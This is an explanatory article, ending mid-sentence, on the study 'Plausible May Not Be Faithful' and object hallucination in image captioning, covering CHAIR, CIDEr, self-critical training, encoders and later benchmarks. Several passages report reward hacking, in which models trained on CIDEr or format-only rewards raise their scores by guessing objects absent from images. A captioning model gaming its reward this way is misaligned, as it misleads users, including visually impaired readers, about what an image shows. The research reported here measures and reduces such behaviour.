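# "Plausible May Not Be Faithful", the study of object hallucination in image captioning co-authored by Ziwei Ji

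## What is object hallucination, and how did the paper measure it?

Object hallucination occurs when a model describing an image mentions an object that the image does not contain. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dresser. A person wrote that all the drawers were closed and that there was "something on top". A captioning model called OFA, after extra training meant to raise its score on a standard test of caption quality, wrote "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it", but the photograph shows no mirror. Mirrors often stand on chests of drawers, so a reader could not catch the mistake from the text alone. The paper's title refers to captions like this one, which are plausible but not faithful, meaning that the image does not support them.

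"Plausible May Not Be Faithful" is by Wenliang Dai, Zihan Liu, Ziwei Ji, Dan Su and Pascale Fung, who did the work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The paper does not specify their individual contributions. They posted a preprint in October 2022 and published the final version in May 2023 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their definition of hallucination draws on *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which Ji led and Dai, Su and Fung co-wrote. The survey defines hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, even if it is fluent. In image captioning, the source is the image. Dai and colleagues study only object hallucination and leave other kinds of visual hallucination to future work.

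Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues had already measured object hallucination in an earlier generation of models in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They cited research finding that many visually impaired people who use automatic captions prefer a correct caption to a complete one. In 2022, Dai and colleagues extended the study of object hallucination to models first trained on millions of images and texts, which one might have expected to hallucinate less.

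### The models and the two test sets

A captioning model of this kind has an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, and a text generator, which uses those vectors to write the caption word by word. By 2022, developers usually trained such models in two stages. In the first, vision-language pretraining (VLP), the model learns from images paired with text, much of it from the web. The models OSCAR and VinVL used 6.5 million pairs, and BLIP used 129 million. The second stage, finetuning, is a shorter round of training on captioning itself, using captions that people wrote for the purpose.

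Dai and colleagues finetuned models on 82,000 images from COCO Caption, a collection of everyday photographs with at least five human captions each, and held back 5,000 for testing. This is an in-domain test because the test photographs resemble the training ones. For a harder test, they used NoCaps, whose images come from Open Images, a dataset with 600 object classes, and show many kinds of objects that COCO lacks. On the out-of-domain part of NoCaps, a model finetuned on COCO has to describe objects that its finetuning never covered.

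### How CHAIR works

The measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects that a caption names with a list of objects known to be in the image, and it comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects named in the captions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

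Suppose a model writes four captions that name ten objects in total, and two of those objects, both in the same caption, are not in the pictures. CHAIR_i is then 2/10, or 20%, and CHAIR_s is 1/4, or 25%. If the two errors were in different captions, CHAIR_i would still be 20%, but CHAIR_s would be 50%. Lower scores are better on both metrics. Neither penalises omissions, so a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects.

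To find the objects in a caption, a program splits it into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms. The list maps specific words to 80 broad COCO categories, so "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all become "dog". Without this step, "dog" would count as a hallucination if the human caption had "puppy" instead. Compounds also need care, because "hot dog" should not count as "dog".

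Rohrbach and colleagues listed the objects actually present in each image by combining the labels that COCO's annotators attached to outlined objects with the objects that people named in their captions. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables" in captions, and people writing captions leave out much of what is in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the measured hallucination rate too high. Dai and colleagues combined both sources in the same way on COCO.

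NoCaps needed a new list of categories, which Dai and colleagues built from the 600 classes in the Open Images hierarchy. They kept every category that has subcategories, plus every category with nothing above or below it, which left 139 broad categories. They then mapped the finer classes onto the broader ones, as on COCO.

Besides this extension, the October 2022 preprint claimed to improve CHAIR_i, but it misstated the existing formula. It gave the metric as the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects in the ground truth, objected that this would lower the score for crowded pictures, and proposed dividing by the number of objects in the prediction instead. The objection to that formula is fair, but Rohrbach and colleagues had divided by "all objects mentioned" from the start. The published version drops the claim, and its abstract no longer refers to an "improved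 CHAIR metric". The mistake does not affect the results, since the preprint used the correct formula in its own experiments.

### Errors from the list

Rohrbach and colleagues checked CHAIR against human ratings. They had workers rate captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr, a standard score based on word overlap with human captions, had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings, and adding CHAIR_s raised this to 0.321. The gain is small, but it shows that CHAIR holds some information that CIDEr misses. Because the workers rated how much they liked each caption, these results don't show how often CHAIR is right about a particular object.

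In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) tested that directly by manually checking more than 400 of CHAIR's decisions on captions from several models. Because real hallucinations are rare, they reported balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to objects that are present and objects that are not. Blind guessing would score 0.5. CHAIR scored between 0.77 and 0.90 depending on the model. It scored lowest on the large versions of BLIP (0.774) and OFA (0.810), two models that Dai and colleagues also compared. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two such models is therefore weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other.

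The synonym list is one source of error. If a model calls a goose a duck, CHAIR counts no error because both words belong to the category "bird". "Man" and "child" also share a category. These broad categories prevent unfair penalties but also hide some real mistakes, and the 139 categories for NoCaps could do the same.

The measure also misses hallucinated objects that are not on the list of 80 COCO categories. "Mirror" is not on the list, so the caption that mentions a mirror on the dresser would be scored as having no hallucination.

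The ground truth for NoCaps is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues write that they followed the COCO setting, but they do not state whether their list of objects in each image came from the Open Images labels, the human captions or both. They used the validation set because captions for the test set are unavailable, but this does not show that the lists came from captions, since the standard scores require captions anyway. Either source could leave objects out. Geigle and colleagues (2024), in a study of whether training a model to locate objects reduces hallucination, rejected Open Images because annotators had not labelled every object in its pictures, and human captions are inherently incomplete. A model that correctly names an object missing from the list is wrongly counted as hallucinating. I would therefore trust large differences between models on NoCaps more than the absolute rates,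 though even the differences may overstate hallucination in a model that mentions more of the background.

Two later measures do not use the fixed list. One is OpenCHAIR, a benchmark of about 5,000 synthetic images built by Ben-Kish and colleagues. A language model writes captions that mention varied objects, and an image generator turns them into pictures. When a captioning model is tested on these pictures, a language model judges whether each object in its caption fits the original text. OpenCHAIR covers about 2,400 types of object instead of 80, and its balanced accuracy in the same manual check was 0.93 to 0.95. However, the image generator may draw things that the original text did not mention, and a captioning model that correctly names one of them may lose points.

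*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) kept real images and human reference captions but replaced string matching. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and a second program pairs each with the most similar object in the references or in the output of an object detector. A poor match indicates a hallucination, and the worst match sets the score for the whole caption. On captions that experts had labelled for errors, ALOHa identified a hallucinated object in 20.3% of the faulty captions, against 6.7% for CHAIR. On NoCaps captions into which the researchers had inserted a wrong object, the figures were 45.2% and 14.4%. CHAIR did better on COCO captions altered in a similar way, with 79% against 40%, because every inserted word came from its own list. CHAIR therefore works reasonably well on COCO but poorly outside it, although the NoCaps comparison used its standard COCO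 list and so did not test the 139 categories of Dai and colleagues.

### Caption length and the wording of the prompt

The models that Dai and colleagues studied write one short sentence in the style of COCO. Within a year the field had moved to large vision-language models (LVLMs), which join an image encoder to a large language model and follow written instructions. These models will write a paragraph if asked, and CHAIR turned out to be very sensitive to caption length.

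Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used Dai and colleagues' COCO results for OSCAR, VinVL, OFA and BLIP as a baseline. Those four models had a CHAIR_s between 8.8% and 13.0%. Li, Du and colleagues also ran five large vision-language models on COCO images, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for "a short caption of the image" and the other for "a brief description of the given image".

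| Model | CHAIR_s, "short caption" | Average length | CHAIR_s, "brief description" | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% | 35.8 | 76.8% | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 32.7% | 64.3 | 62.7% | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0% | 11.6 | 36.2% | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% | 24.7 | 31.5% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% | 8.5 | 3.4% | 7.5 |

LLaVA's rate nearly doubled and mPLUG-Owl's tripled. InstructBLIP, which Dai and Fung also worked on, stayed under 4%, but its captions were only about eight words long with either prompt. It is hard to tell from these figures whether its rate was low because it recognized objects more accurately or just because its captions were short.

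Longer captions are more likely to contain an error partly because they name more objects. If a model gets 5% of the objects it names wrong, independently of one another, a caption with three objects contains an error about 14% of the time, and a caption with ten objects about 40% of the time. But the number of objects can't explain the whole effect, because LLaVA's CHAIR_i, which is a rate per object, also rose in the longer captions, from 10.5% to 18.8%.

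In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between average caption length and hallucination, but the captions they examined averaged nine words, so this is not much of a contradiction. They did notice that false objects tended to come late in the sentence, and suspected that the preceding words had prompted them. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) take a related view in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They confirm that longer answers contain more hallucination but attribute this to the model's reliance on context, not to length as such.

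*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) describes an experiment in which InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl were prompted for both short and long captions on COCO. The two models hallucinated at similarly high rates in long captions, which suggests InstructBLIP's good score in 2023 owed much to its short captions.

The problem is milder for the older models because they were all finetuned on COCO and so write the same sort of sentence. Their scores are reasonably comparable with each other, but not with those of a model that writes ninety-word captions.

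### Asking the model directly: POPE and NOPE

Li and colleagues proposed measuring hallucination without captions. Their method, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks the model questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" and counts the correct answers. They chose 500 COCO images and asked six questions about each, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The last way produces the hardest questions because the absent objects are likely to be in such a scene, as a fork is when there is a dining table.

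InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the questions correctly when the absent objects were picked at random and 74.4% when they were chosen to mislead. LLaVA scored 54.4% and 50.8%, barely better than chance, because it answered yes almost every time. MultiModal-GPT also answered yes to nearly every question.

Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) had a standard deviation of 0.78, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIR_i across four caption prompts. I don't find this convincing as it stands, because a model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 66.7 on this test, and LLaVA's four scores ran from 66.7 to 68.7. Scores that close to 66.7 will look stable whatever the wording. Their comparison of answers with captions gives better support. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of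 the 1,303 objects it said were absent, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445, so the answers do have something to do with what the models write. Still, POPE measures a model's tendency to hallucinate and, as Petryk and colleagues point out, cannot locate the error in a given caption.

Dai, Ji and Fung helped develop another alternative to CHAIR, presented in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. In it, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024) criticise CHAIR for needing a new category list for every dataset, and note that the lists differ in detail between studies, citing the paper by Dai and colleagues as one example. NOPE consists of open questions whose correct answer is a word like "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". Such questions made up only about 0.4% of the existing datasets for visual question answering, so the team generated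 29,500 more. ChatGPT listed objects that would suit a scene but were missing from its description, then reworded a template question about each. Human reviewers judged about 92% of a sample to be valid.

The team tested ten models on these questions together with similar ones from older datasets. The best model, GIT, got 9.5% right, compared with 41% on ordinary questions. The low scores partly reflect strict scoring, which requires an exact match with the expected word. Under a looser rule that accepts any of the listed negative words, GIT rises to 17.9%. Lovenia and colleagues concede that a model asked where the spoon is scores zero under both rules if it replies that there is no spoon in the picture. Some of the apparent hallucination is therefore a matter of phrasing. NOPE does test something that POPE does not, since asking where the spoon is implies that there is one, and the model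 has to reject that premise.

### CHAIR in current use

None of these alternatives has displaced CHAIR. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that CHAIR is limited to COCO objects and presents ALOHa as a response, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists CHAIR with OpenCHAIR among the early works. *Look Carefully* (2026), which keeps the same 80 categories, and *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) both still use CHAIR, along with POPE.

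CHAIR's name and formulas have not changed since 2018, but the test has. These two papers sample 500 COCO images and ask for a detailed description, which in the steering paper may run to 140 tokens (words or pieces of words). Dai and colleagues scored single-sentence captions on 5,000 images, so a CHAIR_s of 10% in their tables measures something quite different from a CHAIR_s of 10% in a 2026 paper.

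## Do captioning models with better standard scores hallucinate more?

Among the models that Dai and colleagues compared, those with higher scores for caption quality mostly hallucinated fewer objects. However, training a model specifically to raise its score can increase hallucination. For one model, it raised the share of captions with a false object by half on unfamiliar images. Part of the reason is that the standard scores are based on comparing a caption with other captions, not with the image.

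### What CIDEr measures

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about the same image. Their program cuts each caption into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. Each n-gram gets a weight that grows with its frequency in the caption and shrinks with the number of images whose human captions contain it. "A" therefore counts for almost nothing and "giraffe" for a lot. The weights form a vector, and the program averages the cosine between the caption's vector and the vector of each human caption:

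$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

Here c is the model's caption, s_1 to s_m are the human captions, and g^n holds the weights for n-grams of length n. The final score is the average over the four lengths. The COCO evaluation server uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which multiplies the score by ten. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100, so scores above 100 are common.

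Other standard scores also work on text alone. BLEU measures how many of a caption's n-grams appear in the human captions, METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations the captions mention.

A false object lowers a caption's CIDEr score because its weight matches nothing in the human captions, but correct words around it can make up for the loss. In a simplified case that uses only single words, a human caption contains "woman" with a weight of 1, and "phone" and "sitting" with a weight of 2 each. A caption with only "woman" and "phone" has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the human caption. A caption that adds "sitting" and a false "bench", also with a weight of 2, has a similarity of 0.83.

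In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, one model captioned a photograph without a bench "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and scored 0.87. Another model wrote the correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", and scored 0.54. SPICE also favoured the false caption, while METEOR slightly favoured the correct one. In a separate experiment, they blocked a model from naming COCO objects that were not in the image. Its caption for one photograph changed from a cat on a bed to a bed with a blanket and a pillow. The photograph had no cat, but removing it from the caption lowered CIDEr from 69.7 to 52.5.

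Rohrbach and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.26 between CIDEr and the absence of hallucination in captions from three models. Captions with higher scores were therefore somewhat less likely to contain a false object, but the link was weak.

Vedantam and colleagues expected that developers might game the metric, and CIDEr-D includes penalties for repeated words and for captions that are longer or shorter than the human ones. Neither penalty targets false objects, and the length penalty may discourage shorter, more cautious captions. It reduces a caption's score against a human caption to about 80% if the caption is four words shorter.

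### How self-critical sequence training works

In ordinary finetuning, a model learns to predict each word of a human caption from the image and the words before it. CIDEr can't be the target of this training because it applies only to finished captions and gives no gradient, the signal that tells the training program how to adjust the model. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, solved this with a form of reinforcement learning, known as SCST. For each training image:

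1. The model writes a "greedy" caption by choosing the most likely word at every step.
2. It writes a second caption by drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
3. A program computes the CIDEr of both captions and subtracts the greedy score from the sampled one.
4. If the difference is positive, training makes the sampled caption more likely. If it is negative, training makes that caption less likely.

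In symbols, with r for the CIDEr score, w^s for the sampled caption and ŵ for the greedy one, the gradient of the training loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\left(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

Suppose the greedy caption scores 1.0 and the sampled caption 1.2. Training then reinforces every word of the sampled caption with the same factor of 0.2. If the sampled caption names an object that isn't in the image but scores well because of its other words, training reinforces the object's name too.

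SCST raised the best CIDEr score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7, and many developers adopted it as a final training stage. The reward initially led to trivial fragments such as "with a", which Rennie and colleagues fixed by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word.

### What happened to the pretrained models

Dai and colleagues compared published models with and without SCST, except for BLIP, which they included only without it. The NoCaps columns cover the out-of-domain images, and blank cells mark combinations without a reported result.

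| Model | SCST | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIR_s, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps | CHAIR_s, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | no | 117.6 | 13.0% | | |
| OSCAR Base | yes | 134.2 | 13.5% | | |
| VinVL Base | no | 129.3 | 10.0% | 83.1 | 21.2% |
| VinVL Base | yes | 140.4 | 10.9% | 87.5 | 32.1% |
| VinVL Large | no | 130.8 | 10.5% | | |
| VinVL Large | yes | 140.9 | 10.6% | | |
| BLIP Base | no | 133.3 | 8.9% | 112.1 | 10.5% |
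| BLIP Large | no | 136.7 | 8.8% | 115.3 | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | no | 140.5 | 8.9% | 103.2 | 10.2% |
| OFA Large | yes | 149.5 | 8.1% | 113.1 | 12.4% |

About one in ten captions generated for COCO images contained a false object. SCST had its clearest effect on VinVL Base with NoCaps images, where CIDEr improved but CHAIR_s rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. CHAIR_i also rose, from 12.1% to 17.4%, so the model was not just naming more objects at the same error rate. For an image of a green rubbish bin with an orange face on it, VinVL Base described "a face painted on it" before SCST and "a picture of a dog on it" afterwards.

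OFA Large is a partial exception. SCST lowered its CHAIR_s on COCO from 8.9% to 8.1% but raised it on NoCaps from 10.2% to 12.4%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the side effect is milder in a well-pretrained model, but their general statement that SCST "harms the faithfulness of generated captions" does not fit OFA's COCO result.

The COCO differences are also small enough to be chance. The paper gives no error margins, but they can be roughly estimated. With 5,000 captions and a rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for one model and 0.6 for the difference between two, if their errors are independent. On that assumption, none of the four changes on COCO reaches two standard errors. The NoCaps increase for VinVL Base is much less likely to be chance. Even if only 1,000 of the 4,500 validation images were out-of-domain, it would be more than five standard errors,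 while OFA's increase would be under two.

Dai and colleagues also argue that a better score can go with more hallucination when neither model has had SCST. For example, VinVL Large beats VinVL Base on CIDEr (130.8 to 129.3) but has a higher CHAIR_s (10.5% to 10.0%). This is weak evidence for the claim, because the CHAIR_s gap is less than one standard error by the same estimate. The true standard error is probably smaller, since both models described the same images and their errors are likely to overlap. But the gap would reach two standard errors only if VinVL Large also hallucinated on nearly nine-tenths of the images where VinVL Base did.

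Across model families, by contrast, higher CIDEr scores go with less hallucination. Without SCST, OSCAR has the lowest CIDEr on COCO and the most hallucination, VinVL is in the middle on both, and BLIP and OFA have the highest CIDEr and the least hallucination. On NoCaps, BLIP and OFA again beat VinVL on both measures. The families differ in design and pretraining data, so this doesn't show that a higher CIDEr causes less hallucination, but it does rule out a general trade-off between high CIDEr and low hallucination. The table supports the narrower claim that optimising CIDEr can increase hallucination, mainly on images unlike those used for finetuning.

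### The same effect in smaller models

Rohrbach and colleagues had reported similar results in 2018 for models without large-scale pretraining. They tested five models on COCO before and after SCST:

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIR_s before | CHAIR_s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
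| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but hallucination rose only for the three with attention, a mechanism for focusing on parts of the image. The increase for TopDown is far larger than any COCO change in the 2022 study.

Some of the increase may come from beam search, the method the models used to generate these captions. It keeps several partial captions and continues the most promising ones. When Rohrbach and colleagues kept only one partial caption at a time, Att2In had a CHAIR_s of 10.8% after SCST, the same as its beam-search rate before SCST.

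Dai and colleagues correctly credit this earlier finding to Rohrbach and colleagues in their introduction, but credit it to Rennie and colleagues in another passage. Rennie and colleagues had actually reported, judging by eye, that attention models trained with SCST described images more accurately.

One of their examples, a photograph of a boat in an unusual setting, shows both possibilities. After SCST, a group of attention models correctly mentioned "a blue boat". A group of FC models, which lack attention, described parked bikes before SCST and "a statue of a man on a bike with a building" afterwards. Both FC captions were wrong, but the average log probability per word rose from about −1.0 to −0.38, so the models had become more confident in their mistake.

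### Why a better CIDEr might bring more false objects

Dai and colleagues suggest that SCST favours words with a high cosine similarity to the human captions "in the vision-language representation space". Taken literally, this can't be right, because the cosine in CIDEr compares weighted word counts and doesn't use the image or any learned representation of it. A simpler version of the idea is that SCST favours words that people often use about similar scenes, whether or not they fit the image. Rohrbach and colleagues had already suggested that CIDEr does not penalise hallucination enough.

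The simplified example from earlier shows how this could encourage guessing. Suppose the human caption contains "woman", "phone", "sitting" and one more object with a weight of 2. A caption with only the first three words has a cosine of 0.83. Adding the right object raises this to 1, and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.69. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than about a 45% chance of being right. A model trained on this reward could learn to make guesses that are wrong about half the time. More of its guesses would be wrong on unfamiliar images. This would fit the NoCaps results, but neither study tested this explanation.

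Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about language models in general. Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing scores better than answering "I don't know". They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score answers, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

### Does training for a reward still increase hallucination?

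Developers now often train large vision-language models with rewards for correct answers to questions about images. One common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. Like SCST, it compares a model's output with other outputs from the same model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight models trained to reason at length against the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on all five tests of visual perception and hallucination, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In a further comparison, the original models did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came second, and models that first had supervised training on examples came last, so the reward is not the only possible cause. Longer reasoning also reduced the models' attention to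 the image, although accuracy was best at a moderate length.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's visual ability during training. In two separate runs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems for 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates fell from 45.5% to about 41%. This is the closest recent parallel to the SCST result, though the test measures whether a model can locate something, not whether it names absent objects. In a shorter experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the same ability improved slightly.

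Ye and colleagues also replaced every training image with a plain grey one. The smaller model still made about half of the usual gain on the geometry test, and the larger one nearly four-fifths, so much of the improvement evidently didn't depend on seeing the training images. When they designed problems that could only be solved by looking, the larger model's accuracy at finding an unnamed point, such as the lowest one in a plot, rose from 42.5% to 87.5%.

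The choice of reward matters in other experiments too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on charts, rewarding only the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold, but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Rewards that checked the answer raised accuracy much more for the same gain in reward. For captioning, *CCCaption* (2026) attributes verbose descriptions and severe hallucination to earlier reinforcement learning methods, and proposes rewarding completeness and correctness together.

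*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* describes a reward that combines the share of named objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption names. The reward includes the second share because CHAIR does not penalize omissions. Training InstructBLIP on this reward reduced hallucination by up to 41% on COCO, so reinforcement learning can also make captions more faithful.

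A model that makes fewer errors may still make the ones people find hardest to notice. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) calls these "elusive" hallucinations, such as describing a boat as wooden when its material is hard to determine from the picture. It warns that rewarding accuracy alone may make hallucinations harder for people to detect. Three models trained with a reward that accounted for how hard hallucinations are to detect were 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points more accurate on the elusive cases than when trained for accuracy alone.

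### Improving both scores at once

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, reduced hallucination without retraining the model. Their method, ResOT, moves the model's internal representations towards those associated with faithful descriptions as it generates text. On detailed COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s fell from 51.4% to 29.2%, while BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, rose from 0.174 to 0.233. Both scores also improved for mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP.

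This is good evidence that a standard score and faithfulness can improve together, but Zhao and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by their effect on CHAIR_i and BLEU-1, using separate validation data, so they were looking for settings that improved both. Shorter captions could also help both scores, because BLEU-1 measures the share of a caption's words that appear in the human captions, which are short. GPT-4o rated the new LLaVA-1.5 captions as slightly less detailed, but the other two models' captions as slightly more detailed. On a separate benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 named 48.2% of the objects present, compared with 48.7% before, so leaving things out is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

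### How often do leading models hallucinate?

The three models in that experiment are old and open, and their rates are weak evidence of how often the leading commercial models hallucinate. Tests of more recent systems mostly use questions instead of captions. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on object hallucination across several images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% correctly and GPT-5 63.1%, against an average of 36.1%. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a video hallucination benchmark, found that newer models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did noticeably better than the 15 models in its main comparison.

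High scores on visual benchmarks are not a reliable substitute for such tests. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from several benchmarks and gave the questions to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy, and they could describe and reason about images they had never received. All of these models now have successors, and none of the three benchmarks gives a caption hallucination rate that can be compared with the 10% that Dai and colleagues found in 2022.

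## Which image encoders and pretraining choices go with less hallucination?

Dai and colleagues found that the choice of image encoder moderately affected hallucination, and the best encoder was a large one that cuts the image into small patches. Pretraining the model to write text about images mattered much more for unfamiliar pictures, cutting the share of captions with a false object by more than half. Two other common pretraining objectives, which teach a model to match images with texts, had almost no effect.

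### The test bed

Because the published models differ in several ways at once, Dai and colleagues built their own captioning model with interchangeable image encoders. The text generator was always BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters trained only on text. BERT normally predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, but it can write a sentence from left to right if its attention covers only the preceding words. They finetuned each combination in the same way, with ten passes through COCO Caption.

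"Plausible May Not Be Faithful" tests three types of image encoder. Region features come from an object detector, Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around the objects it finds and produces a vector for each box. The generator receives no information about the rest of the image. Grid features come from a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and produces a vector for each cell of a grid. Patch features come from a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector that includes its position, and combines information across all the patches. In the name ViT-B/32, "B" stands for the base size and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels.

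The encoders also differed in their training. The detectors learned from labelled boxes in COCO and in Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated images. The grid and patch encoders came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

| Encoder | Type | Parameters | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIR_s, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps | CHAIR_s, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD-RN101 | region | 45M | 110.6 | 15.9% | 40.5 | 49.0% |
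| ResNeXt-152 | region | 60M | 115.9 | 12.9% | 45.1 | 41.1% |
| RN50×4 | grid | 83M | 107.6 | 19.1% | 41.6 | 49.9% |
| RN50×16 | grid | 160M | 111.6 | 15.8% | 47.5 | 45.2% |
| RN50×64 | grid | 401M | 115.8 | 13.2% | 56.2 | 36.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | patch | 84M | 108.9 | 17.9% | 44.4 | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | patch | 82M | 111.8 | 14.7% | 51.9 | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | patch | 290M | 120.7 | 11.6% | 59.8 | 33.5% |

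### Are patches best?

Dai and colleagues conclude that patch features perform best and that smaller patches reduce hallucination. The evidence is stronger for the second claim. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are nearly the same size and were trained on the same data, but ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, had a CHAIR_s (the share of captions with at least one false object) 3.2 points lower on COCO and 4.5 points lower on NoCaps. By the same rough estimate as for the SCST results, the COCO gap is more than four standard errors, and the NoCaps gap is about two if only 1,000 of the images were out-of-domain.

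Halving the width of the patches quadruples their number, so the encoder has to do more computation and the generator gets four times as many vectors. The comparison doesn't show whether the finer detail or the extra computation helped.

Within the CLIP family, patch-based encoders also hallucinated less than grid-based ones. RN50×4 is about as large as the two small vision transformers but hallucinated more than either on both test sets. Among the largest encoders, ViT-L/14 hallucinated less than RN50×64 despite having fewer parameters.

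The case against region features is weaker. ResNeXt-152 is smaller than ViT-B/16, yet it had a lower CHAIR_s on both test sets. The gap on NoCaps was small, and CHAIR_i, the share of named objects that are false, was nearly equal there (30.5% and 30.3%). Only ViT-L/14 clearly beat ResNeXt-152 on both sets, and it is almost five times as large. The detectors had an advantage on COCO because their training covered the same object categories that CHAIR checks. But the table includes no region encoder as large as ViT-L/14, so it can't show that patches are generally better than regions.

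Dai and colleagues also write that region encoders get dramatically worse on out-of-domain images. But CHAIR_s roughly tripled for every encoder type, so most of this decline isn't specific to region encoders. Their decline does seem somewhat larger. The region encoder ResNeXt-152 and the grid encoder RN50×64 had similar scores on COCO (12.9% and 13.2%), but ResNeXt-152 was worse on NoCaps (41.1% and 36.6%). BUTD-RN101 and RN50×16 show the same pattern. The grid encoders in these pairs are much larger and were trained on far more varied images, which could explain the difference just as well.

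Dai and colleagues offer explanations for these results but do not test them. For grids, they conjecture that convolutional networks connect the features of a single object less well because they focus on small areas of an image and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. For regions, they suggest that the generator has too little context to make up for the detector's mistakes, and that the detector can't adapt because it stays fixed during finetuning.

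The conjecture about grids assumes that vision transformers are better at representing an object as a whole, but some evidence contradicts this. *SDCD* (2026) reports that a standard ViT-B/16 and CLIP's ViT-L/14 still recognized images surprisingly well when their overall structure was severely disrupted. It describes such encoders as treating an image as a "bag of patches", relying more on local textures than on how the parts fit together. This casts doubt on the proposed reason for the patches' advantage, though it doesn't show that convolutional networks handle structure any better.

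### Three pretraining objectives

In the second set of experiments, Dai and colleagues kept ViT-L/14 and added a round of pretraining before the COCO finetuning. They compared three existing pretraining objectives.

Image-text contrastive learning (ITC) gives each image and each text a vector, then pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. For one image, the loss is

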